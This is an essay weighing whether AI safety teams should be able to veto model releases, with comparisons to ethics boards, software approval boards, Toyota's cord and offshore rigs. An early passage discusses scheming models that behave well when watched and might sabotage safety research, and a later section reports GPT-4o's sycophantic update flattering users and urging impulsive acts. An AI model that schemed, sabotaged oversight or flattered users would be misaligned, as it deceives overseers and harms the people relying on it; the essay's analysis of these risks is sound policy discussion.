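The problem will probably get harder as models improve. Many people who work on AI safety hope companies will produce a safety case for each powerful system, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe enough for its intended use. A high-assurance safety case would have to show that the chance of a catastrophe is very low, perhaps a fraction of 1%. There are good reasons to doubt that companies could do this for systems that outperform the best human experts, especially if such systems arrive within a few years.

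One reason is that a thief could run a stolen model without the company's safeguards, so a convincing case has to cover attacks by the most capable states. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, calls that level of security "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies.

Another is scheming, in which a model hides its aims and behaves well because it expects people to be watching. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence against scheming, because a scheming model would behave well too. Suppose that, after encouraging tests, experts still put the chance of scheming at 2%, and the standard is 0.2%. They would then need further evidence that is about ten times as likely to turn up if the model is honest as if it is scheming. The company could try to show instead that its monitoring would stop even a hostile model from doing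 much damage, but it would be relying on new systems it had built in a hurry. Earlier AI models might speed up the research, although the company would then have to show that they hadn't sabotaged it.

A model can be safe even if no one can prove it. If four in five models without such proof were safe, a veto holder who insisted on near-certainty would block the four safe models along with the unsafe one.

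Companies' published risk arguments are more modest. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low, though it thought the evidence might still support the lower rating. A veto holder could work with statements like these if they wanted a reasonable estimate, but not if they wanted proof.

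### Who sets the standard of proof

Supporters of a veto can reply that the demand for proof, rather than the veto, blocks releases, because a chief executive who honestly applied the same standard would stop the same models.

Anthropic's old policy gives this reply some support, because its strict standard caused trouble even though no safety team held a veto. The policy, which executives applied, called for a pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company changed the policy partly because it created a perverse incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it.

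But Anthropic dealt with the problem by dropping the commitment to pause. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". (In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot steer toward the Sirens.) Executives can relax a standard they find too strict, whereas a safety team with a veto could keep insisting on it, or even make it stricter if the team also wrote it. So it matters who applies the standard, even if the standard is the original reason a release is blocked.

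A company could reduce the risk of blocking too many releases by having its board set the safety standard in advance and letting the veto holder judge only whether a model meets it. The standard need not require proof that a model is safe. If releasing an unsafe model would do 20 times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good, the veto holder should block a model once the chance that it is unsafe passes 1 in 21, or about 5%.

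The standard would also need a rule for unclear evidence. In biology, Anthropic treated its models as if they might be dangerous and, as a precaution, added safeguards, including classifiers that screen users' questions and the models' answers. It found the burden reasonable. Under a rule like that, doubt leads to a block only when no adequate safeguard is available. No adequate safeguard is available yet against theft by the most capable states, and a chief executive who followed the rule would have to hold back the same models as a safety team with a veto.

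## What binding vetoes did in medical research, software and manufacturing

The error rates in the false-alarm calculations so far were invented. For decades, some organisations have let insiders stop work, and their records give an idea of how often such a power blocks good work and how long the delays last. Ethics boards at American universities and hospitals can refuse a medical study before it begins. Boards at banks and other large companies can refuse a change to software. Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop it, and workers on offshore oil rigs have a similar right.

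### Ethics boards that officials cannot overrule

An institutional review board, or IRB, is a committee that reviews research on human beings before it starts. In 1974, Congress required these boards for much federally funded research, after the press exposed a study at Tuskegee, Alabama, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution.

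Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution* (45 CFR 46.112), university or hospital officials may reject a study that the review board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not, even if they are sure it is safe. The Food and Drug Administration has an almost identically worded rule for the trials it regulates, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by institution*.

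This is the closest match to a release veto in any of these fields. In one respect it is stronger than a veto in a company's safety framework, because a university cannot repeal a federal rule when its board becomes inconvenient. The institution does appoint the board's members, though, and it can often send a study to an outside board instead. (Separate committees monitor the results of many clinical trials once they are under way, but those usually only advise.)

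*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green and colleagues, 2006) describes how 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs handled the same low-risk study. The researchers had designed it to qualify for expedited review, in which one or a few experienced board members can approve a study without a full meeting. Ten sites gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, one exempted it from review, and one rejected it as too risky.

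Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% wanted any change to the substance or procedure of the study. Most of the other requests concerned the wording of the consent form. Two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

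Only one site in 43 refused the study, so the main drawback was delay. Most medical studies are still worth doing nine months later, but rivals may have overtaken an AI model by then.

These reviewers all judged the same study under the same federal rules, yet their answers ranged from "no review needed" to "too dangerous". If safety teams' judgements vary as much, whether a company with a single safety team releases a model will depend partly on who is on that team.

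*Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* describes a patient-safety project at five hospitals, where approval took from six weeks to six months. One board found the project exempt, while another put it through full committee review and required verbal consent from patients and operating-room staff. But in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, all 14 hospitals approved the same improvement study without asking for revisions.

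Researchers whose applications to institutional review boards went badly have more reason to publish papers about the process, so the literature probably makes the boards look worse than they are. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) concluded that the boards do burden research, but that the evidence is too limited to say how much, except for research at several sites.

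### The Keystone checklist

Critics of ethics boards often cite the Keystone project, in which intensive-care units across Michigan adopted a short checklist for inserting catheters into large veins. Pronovost and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006 that the units' median rate of bloodstream infections fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months.

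In 2007 the federal Office for Human Research Protections, acting on a complaint, found that the project was research on human subjects and had gone ahead without proper review or consent. Johns Hopkins University, which led the research, stopped collecting data. After a public outcry, the office allowed the work to continue in February 2008.

This is a weaker example of a harmful veto than it appears, because the ethics board at Johns Hopkins had exempted the project from review. The regulator stepped in later, partly because it thought the board had been too lax. An AI safety team's veto would not cause that kind of stoppage, although outside regulation might.

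The episode may still have made boards more cautious by showing them that approving a study with too little scrutiny can lead to a federal investigation. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research*, a paper about research on improving care, warns that unclear guidelines and worries about liability can lead boards to apply unnecessary standards. This fits the argument that fear of blame makes reviewers block too much.

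### What the boards prevent

Long delays might be justified if ethics boards prevented enough harm, but nobody has a good estimate of how much they prevent. When a board stops a dangerous study, there are no injured patients to count. Boards also deter researchers from proposing such studies.

A 2011 systematic review by Abbott and Grady found 43 empirical studies of American review boards. The studies contained a lot of evidence about how boards vary, but Abbott and Grady still saw a need for research on whether the boards protect participants. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, called for the government to examine the boards' effectiveness.

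*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study by Lidz and colleagues, who observed 104 reviews by 20 board panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. Half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. In 21% of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, the panels did not address ways to reduce it. Some members may have settled these points before the meeting, but the panels seem to have spent much of their effort on paperwork.

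An AI safety team could easily fall into the same habit, because it is simpler to check that a product team has filled in every part of a safety report than to work out whether the report is right.

The GAO had run a more direct test in 2009. Its investigators invented a medical device company and sent three boards a plan to pour a gel into patients' abdomens after surgery. Two boards rejected the plan as unsafe, and the third, a commercial board that earned fees from reviews, approved it. Three boards are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is some evidence that boards stop dangerous studies and that a company able to choose its reviewer may find one that approves them.

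### Replacing many boards with one

The federal government responded to complaints about delay by reducing the number of review boards that could hold up the same study. Since January 2018 the National Institutes of Health has required most of the multi-site studies it funds in the United States to use a single board. A similar rule for other federally funded research took effect in January 2020. The government wanted to make review more efficient without weakening the protection of participants, and it is unclear how far it has succeeded. Hospitals must still make agreements with the chosen board and do some checks of their own.

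A single board avoids conflicting decisions across 43 places, but it may be unusually strict or lax, and there is no longer a second decision to compare with its own. An AI company with one safety team would have the same problem.

### Approval boards for software changes

Companies change their software far more often than hospitals start clinical trials, so the effects of an approval step should be easier to see in software. In many large organisations, significant changes cannot go live without approval from a change advisory board, a committee of managers and technical staff from outside the team that wrote the code.

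The best-known research on these boards comes from DORA, a programme that surveys people who build and run software and is now part of Google. Forsgren, Humble and Kim presented its early results in the book *Accelerate* (2018). Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes their finding that approval by an outside body was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. They called such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

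DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* found that respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. It found no evidence that their changes failed less often. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the highest-performing group.

DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads to larger releases. A team that finishes ten small changes in a fortnight could release each one when it is ready, so if customers' payments start to fail, it has a good idea which change to undo. If the team has to wait for a fortnightly meeting, all ten go out together and it has to work out which one broke the payments. DORA's data supported this explanation.

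Something similar could happen with AI models. A company that expects a long fight over every release might release less often and put more new capabilities into each model, which would give everyone fewer chances to learn from small steps.

### Why the software results prove less than they seem to

DORA's surveys compare organisations at one point in time, so they cannot show that approval boards cause poor performance. DORA observes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals, so organisations with more problems would tend to have more approvals even if the approvals helped. DORA also recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and its own and its sponsors' contacts, which probably brought in many people who already disliked approval boards.

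The figure of 2.6 is also less alarming than it seems, because two of the four measures DORA used to sort respondents into performance groups were how often they released software and how long a change took to go live. Any step that makes people wait will count against them on those measures, whether or not it prevents failures.

The finding about failures is more relevant to a safety veto, but DORA measured failures coarsely. Respondents chose from six bands, the lowest covering failure rates from 0% to 15%, so a board that cut failures from 10% of changes to 5% would have left the organisation in the same band. DORA also counted all failures alike, so its survey could not show whether boards prevented the rare ones that do most of the damage.

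Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, reviewed technology changes made in 2019. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that 1.6% of the changes caused an incident, for a total of more than 13,767 incidents. For major changes the rate was 3.8%. Changes caused 7.4% of incidents that affected customers but 24% of the most severe ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*.

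The boards at these firms approved more than 90% of the major changes the FCA looked at, and some had not rejected a single one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The FCA suggested that the boards might be coordinating changes rather than testing whether they were safe. Teams may also have fixed weak proposals before the board saw them, which is the effect that supporters of a release veto hope for. The approval rate is consistent with either explanation. At that rate, the boards seem unlikely to have paralysed the firms by rejecting changes, though they may still have caused plenty of delay.

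The FCA's review also gives a reason not to dismiss formal controls. According to Regulation Tomorrow, firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer tended to have more successful changes. This is a correlation too, and those firms may have had more experienced staff.

Separating large changes from small ones resolves much of the disagreement. In a different survey, described in Forrester's *The New Change Management*, sending every change to a board regardless of risk did not correlate with fewer failures, but effective change management in general correlated with much better availability. DORA's own guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, advises companies to identify high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny and leave ordinary ones to colleagues and automated tests. It still recommends that boards give input on important decisions that trade speed to market against business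 risk.

Launching a much more capable AI model is a decision of that sort. DORA's research is therefore a good argument against sending every bug fix and minor update to the safety team, but a weak one against a veto over a few major launches a year. DORA does not propose giving boards a veto over such decisions, though.

### Toyota's cord

At Toyota, a worker who notices a loose seat belt can pull a cord that runs along the assembly line. A light and a tune alert the team leader, who comes over to help. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed position, and stops there only if the two have not fixed the problem, according to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026). Another Lean Blog article (2026) puts the time between the pull and the stop at about 5 to 30 seconds, citing Liker and Meier, and adds that most pulls never stop the line.

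Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pull the cord often, but reported figures differ. *The triumph of lean production*, a BBC report (Schifferes, 2007), gives 2,000 pulls a week. Toyota's virtual tour gives 5,000 a day, according to Gemba Academy, when the plant was building 2,000 vehicles a day. The sources may be counting different things or describing different years. If the higher figure is right and every pull stopped a line for one minute, the stops would total 83 hours a day, more than the 72 hours that three lines would run if they never shut down. Toyota can allow so many alarms because each false one disrupts production so little.

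It also employs people to keep stoppages to a minimum. A visitor to one of its plants in Japan, writing for Lean Blog (2012), reported about one team leader for every eight workers. These leaders arrive within seconds and usually solve the problem, or find that there isn't one, before the line has to stop. An AI company could similarly employ enough evaluators and engineers to investigate an objection at once.

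The cord does not work everywhere. Schifferes found that workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs only twice a week, which he blamed on generations of mistrust between workers and managers. These are a reporter's figures for two plants, not a controlled comparison, but better-built trucks probably do not explain a thousandfold difference. Toyota also had to overcome this reluctance at its Kentucky plant. Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024) reports that Fujio Cho, who ran the plant in its early years, was surprised to find workers afraid to pull the cord.

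The supervisor's response seems to matter a great deal. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) argues that the real test of that response comes when a worker has been wrong twice in a row. If the supervisor is annoyed, the worker will probably let the next doubtful seat belt through.

### Stopping work on an oil rig

The same reluctance to stop work is more dangerous offshore. Since 2013, US rules have required offshore oil and gas operators to let anyone on a rig stop a task that creates an imminent risk, without fear of reprisal. Whoever holds "ultimate work authority" on the rig decides when the danger has passed and work can resume.

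Many companies had similar policies before the rules required them, including Transocean, which owned the *Deepwater Horizon*. That rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. In a survey of the crew a few weeks earlier, 46% felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the presidential commission on the disaster.

There is little public data on how often offshore workers stop a job, or for how long. But the survey suggests that people with the right to stop work can still hesitate to use it, especially when stopping is expensive. An idle rig can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, and a postponed AI launch could easily cost more.

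Neither Toyota's cord nor the offshore rule is a true veto, because someone with more authority than the worker decides when work starts again. Their record is therefore better evidence about holds than about vetoes.

### What makes a veto slow things down

These cases differ most obviously in how long a stop lasts. At Toyota a false alarm may stop the line for a few seconds, while an ethics board can take most of a year to approve a harmless study. A block on an AI release would probably last days if the company only had to adjust a filter, and months if it had to retrain the model. Starting the review during training would help, because the safety team could then raise most of its objections before anyone had set a launch date.

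How much a delay matters also depends on whether the company could undo a mistaken release. A bank can often reverse a faulty software change within minutes, so it can reasonably release first and watch what happens. Slow ethics boards are easier to defend than slow software boards because a death in a clinical trial can't be reversed.

AI releases can resemble either case. A company that runs a model on its own computers can at least withdraw it or tighten its safeguards. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, so the release is permanent. A veto is therefore easiest to justify for published weights and for models with new dangerous abilities, and hardest for small updates to a model that people already use.

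Clear criteria matter as well. A Toyota team leader can look at the seat belt, and the worker soon learns whether the alarm was justified. Ethics boards have written rules but still disagree about what counts as too risky, and they rarely find out what would have happened in a study they refused. An AI safety team would be more like an ethics board in both respects. It could make its future decisions more predictable by publishing the reasons for its past decisions.

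Ethics board members lose little when somebody else's study waits a year. Toyota's team leaders have to fix the defect and keep the line moving, so they suffer both when the line stops needlessly and when a defect gets through. Safety staff at an AI company own shares and have colleagues on the product side, so their position is probably closer to that of the team leaders. This should make them less likely than an ethics board to hold up a safe model for months. But supporters want the veto held by people with little to gain from a launch, and the closer a safety team is to the business, the more likely it is to behave like the workers at Dearborn.

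## The objection that a veto empowers one narrow view of risk

Critics worry that the members of an AI company's safety team may all think alike, unlike the clinic boards that reached different verdicts on an identical study partly because their members differed. They argue that safety teams are small, that companies hire for them from overlapping circles, and that their members think mostly about catastrophe. If such a team could stop any release, it would impose its priorities on everyone who uses the company's models, including people who rank the risks differently.

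Safety specialists move between the same few companies. Newsday (2026) reports that seven former leaders of OpenAI formed Anthropic. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. But companies do not appear to publish figures on the training or outlook of their safety staff, so most of the evidence about how narrow their views are is indirect.

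### Too cautious, or cautious about the wrong things

Some critics think safety staff worry too much about speculative dangers. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in November 2023 that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritize preventing human extinction. Reid Hoffman, another early investor, also thinks the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, although Fortune (2023) describes him as much less strident. Both men had money at stake, which is a reason to be cautious about their view of the directors but doesn't make the argument wrong.

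The objection is strongest when nobody can measure the risk. Suppose a model would bring users $10 billion of benefits, and the feared disaster would cost $10 trillion. Blocking the model is right if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who believes the chance is 1 in 100 will block it, and one who believes it is 1 in 100,000 will release it. If everyone on the safety team learned to think about the subject from the same books and colleagues, they may all say 1 in 100, and their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

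Researchers who study bias and social harm make nearly the opposite complaint. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, objected that big AI companies were funding technical safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions that use it. The Edinburgh Futures Institute similarly warns against treating safety as a technical puzzle, because the history of dangerous systems suggests that safety is largely a matter of managing people.

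The complaint persists in recent work. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) cites Lazar and Nelson, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for judging work on any AI harm, whether misinformation or a rogue superintelligence, on its merits.

A veto held by catastrophe specialists could draw money and staff away from the harms it leaves out, even if everyone involved has good intentions. Suppose engineers have six weeks before a launch and two faults to fix, and the safety team can block the release over only one of them. They will fix that one, and the other may have to wait for the next version. An executive who thought a model was biased could still hold it back, because the team could stop a release but could not force one through.

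It is hard to satisfy both groups of critics, because Khosla's complaint suggests that a safety team should have fewer grounds for stopping a release, while Lazar and Nelson's suggests that it should have more. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who finds it absurd to put the survival of civilisation in the same category as the diversity of people in generated pictures. Solana fears capture by a different school of thought, as he suspects that the confusion suits diversity campaigners, whom he considers good at navigating bureaucracies.

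### How separate the research communities are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two fields are by looking at who co-writes papers. They took the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. By their main measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

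The two fields do mix, though. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, about half had used vocabulary from both fields. That overstates the overlap, because a single paper with keywords from both lists is enough to count an author as mixed. A chain of five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher. The figure would have been 21.5% if the labels "safety" and "ethics" were assigned at random, so the gap is real but not large.

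Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the fields of safety and ethics, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two. But shuffling the field labels at random still gave a figure of 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific authors who connect researchers in general, and only a little from the division between safety and ethics.

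The evidence in *AI Safety for Everyone* suggests that AI safety is much like ordinary safety engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) screened 2,783 papers by safety researchers, kept 383 and sorted them into eight groups by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which can cause a model to make classification errors. The few papers directly about existential risk fell into the smallest group.

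But their method was almost certain to produce this result. One of their search terms was "robust", which brings in a lot of work on noisy data. They stopped collecting papers in November 2023, took mainly peer-reviewed work and left out forums such as LessWrong, where people who worry about extinction do much of their arguing. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge most of these limits. Their review shows that a broad field exists, but it is little evidence of which part of that field AI companies hire from.

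Neither study examined a company's safety team, but together they suggest that a company could recruit people with a range of views on risk. If so, a narrow team would reflect the company's choices more than a shortage of candidates.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also warn that if people see safety as a project for those who believe in existential risk, those who don't may resist safety measures altogether. A veto could make this worse. An engineer who thinks the safety team blocked a release because of another group's beliefs will put less effort into fixing the model and more into getting around the block.

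### What OpenAI's criteria leave out

A safety team applies written criteria, and these can narrow its view whatever its members believe. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks a capability closely only if the risk meets five conditions:

- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- The company can measure the capability.
- The harm would reach the framework's bar of mass casualties or vast economic damage.
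- The harm is new, in that nobody could bring it about in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could put it right.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research meet all five conditions. A model that screens job applicants and wrongly rejects older ones would fail three of them, even if it affected millions of people. The harm is plausible, and a company could measure it. But it kills nobody, employers could already buy biased screening software in 2021, and the damage builds up slowly enough for someone to correct it.

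In the 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked categories, saying that the risks did not fit the criteria and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI also removed nuclear and radiological risks from the tracked categories but kept them in the framework as a subject for research.

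If the Safety Advisory Group had a veto under this framework, it could not block a model for being manipulative or unfair. This supports the complaint about neglected harms. It also partly reassures people who fear excessive caution, because a team limited to three kinds of disaster has less power than one that can object to anything.

A veto stops the whole model, and one model may be able to tutor children, suggest diagnoses and find weaknesses in a bank's software. If the safety team blocks it because it can find those weaknesses, the children and patients it could help have to wait, unless the company can release the model with that ability restricted.

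### The flattering update of April 2025

A few days after publishing the revised framework, OpenAI released a model with a fault that the framework did not cover. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, reached all users on 25 April 2025 and made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised that this could harm people's mental health.

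The fault came from training, in which developers score a model's answers and adjust it to produce more of the kind that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the new score, together with other changes, weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

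Before the launch, the model generally did well on formal tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, experienced staff who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the process.

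OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against a few people's unease. It launched the new version because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality faults, as reasons to block a launch. It said testers' impressions could be enough to block one even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Staff had used tests for hallucination and deception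 more to track progress than to block releases.

A veto for the safety team would probably not have prevented this. The framework covers an incremental update only if its capabilities jump unexpectedly, so the Safety Advisory Group would not normally have reviewed it. The people with doubts were specialists in model behaviour. The critics who complain of neglected harms are right on this point, because a team can block a release only over harms it looks for.

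The episode is less helpful to critics who want safety teams to have an advisory role. The testers gave a vague warning, and OpenAI overrode it because of a measure of customer satisfaction. OpenAI then gave such warnings more weight in deciding whether to stop a launch, but it didn't name anyone who could insist on stopping one. This account comes from OpenAI itself, and outsiders can't check how strongly the testers objected.

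### Sam Altman's removal in November 2023

Critics who think safety advocates are too cautious often cite the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Khosla told Fortune a few weeks later that misinformed directors had applied "the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". Farrell (2023), in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, also read the early reporting as a story about belief. He quoted a *New York Times* report that two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism and to the Rationalists, a related community that also worries about AI destroying humanity.

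Later evidence fits this account poorly. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", according to *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

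Toner gave a similar reason under oath in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Newsday reports that she said the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Ilya Sutskever, who was a director and OpenAI's chief scientist at the time of the dismissal, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Altman denied this and told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. The jury found against Musk (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the verdict does not settle whose account of the dismissal is correct.

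Safety did play some part in the board's concerns. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the release of GPT-4 in India as one of the board's red flags. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reports that Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had excused a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board. But a director could object to that without having any view about human extinction, because anybody who relies on a safety review needs to know whether it took place.

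The example is also a poor match for a release veto. The board had legal authority over the company, and no safety team took part in the decision as a body. The directors dismissed an executive rather than blocking a model, and the company agreed to take Altman back four days later. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* (2023) drew the opposite lesson to Khosla's, that commercial interests had beaten the nonprofit meant to restrain them.

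One criticism of the board does apply to vetoes. WilmerHale found that the directors acted in haste, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns, and that they did not expect to destabilise the company. A few like-minded people with the final say can easily make the same mistakes. A safety team with a veto could make them less likely by hearing from the product team before blocking a release and by putting its reasons in writing.

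### Executives have a narrow view too

Supporters of a veto can accept that a safety team has only a partial view and reply that executives do too. A chief executive hears every day about revenue, customers and rivals. In April 2025, evidence that users were happy outweighed the testers' doubts. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded from their years as directors that a company's own governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They have an obvious interest in defending what they did, and two of their successors on the board disputed their account. Still, Khosla's side has never explained why investors' priorities should count as neutral.

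With a veto, two groups with narrow views of risk have to approve a release instead of one. That helps if the groups overlook different things, but it doesn't prevent harms that both overlook, which might well include harm to the job applicants in the earlier example.

The team may also come to share management's view, especially where the chief executive picks its members, as at OpenAI. Management also decides which kinds of safety expert the company employs at all, as the cuts that Lazar and Nelson complained about show. And if Murati's testimony is accurate, an executive can try to avoid the review altogether by saying that a model does not need one. (Boeing's internal certification staff, who checked aircraft on the regulator's behalf while Boeing paid them, had a similar conflict of interest.)

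A safety team therefore looks more likely to be captured by management than by people obsessed with extinction, at least where the chief executive makes the appointments. But the evidence is lopsided, because OpenAI's safety staff have never held a veto over its releases and so have had no chance to abuse one. If a law or an outside body protected them from dismissal, management would be less likely to capture them, and their own shared outlook would matter more. Such protection makes a veto credible, but it also makes it more important to choose the right people to hold it.

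### Widening the membership and the criteria

A company could keep the veto and change who holds it. Roytburg and Miller want conferences to use review panels drawn from both safety and ethics, and a company could draw its safety team from both fields too. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion but does not have to, and the experts have no vote.

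How a mixed panel votes matters as much as who is on it. Suppose five specialists each object to 3% of sound models, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can block a release, the panel will block about 14% of sound models. If blocking takes three votes, the panel will almost never block a sound model. But if a model can help people make a virus and only the biologist on the panel recognises the danger, the other four will outvote the biologist and the company will release the model.

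One compromise is to let each specialist block a release alone, but only on published grounds within their own field. A biologist, for example, could not block a model over its politics. Publishing the grounds also lets outsiders challenge them. Critics can dispute OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion because the company disclosed it in a public document. They would find it much harder to object to a priority that the safety team had never written down.

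Some harms are hard to turn into grounds for a veto. Roytburg and Miller describe a long-standing criticism of AI ethics, that engineers cannot easily act on a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity". They suggest shared tests that would require a model, for example, both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups of people fairly. A company would still have to decide which definition of fairness to use and how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Neither a safety team nor a chief executive has special authority to settle those points, so the board or a regulator should probably set the thresholds.

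Each new ground for a veto also brings more false alarms. A company might therefore limit the veto to harms it cannot undo, and look for faults like flattery in a small trial release, as OpenAI now plans to do in some cases. People who fear too much caution would welcome that limit. Researchers who study bias would have reason to object, because restoring the previous model does not give the job to an applicant the new one rejected.

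## The objection that releases move to less careful competitors

Even a safety team with broad membership and sensible criteria controls only its own company's models. If it blocks a release, some of the people who wanted the model will use a competitor's instead, and the competitor may have taken fewer precautions. Critics argue that a veto could therefore increase the harm it is meant to prevent. AI companies make much the same argument in their safety policies, though they discuss one company holding back alone, not who inside a company can block a release.

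### Anthropic's promise to pause

The perverse incentive in its old policy was only one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its commitment to pause in February 2026. The main one, according to Williams and Freund, was that its competitors might not pause too. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in as the dangers became clearer. By 2026 it thought they cared more about competitiveness and growth, and that one company might find the strictest requirements impossible to meet alone. (The "zone of ambiguity" in its test results had also weakened its case for asking others to act.)

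The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise because of a forecast.

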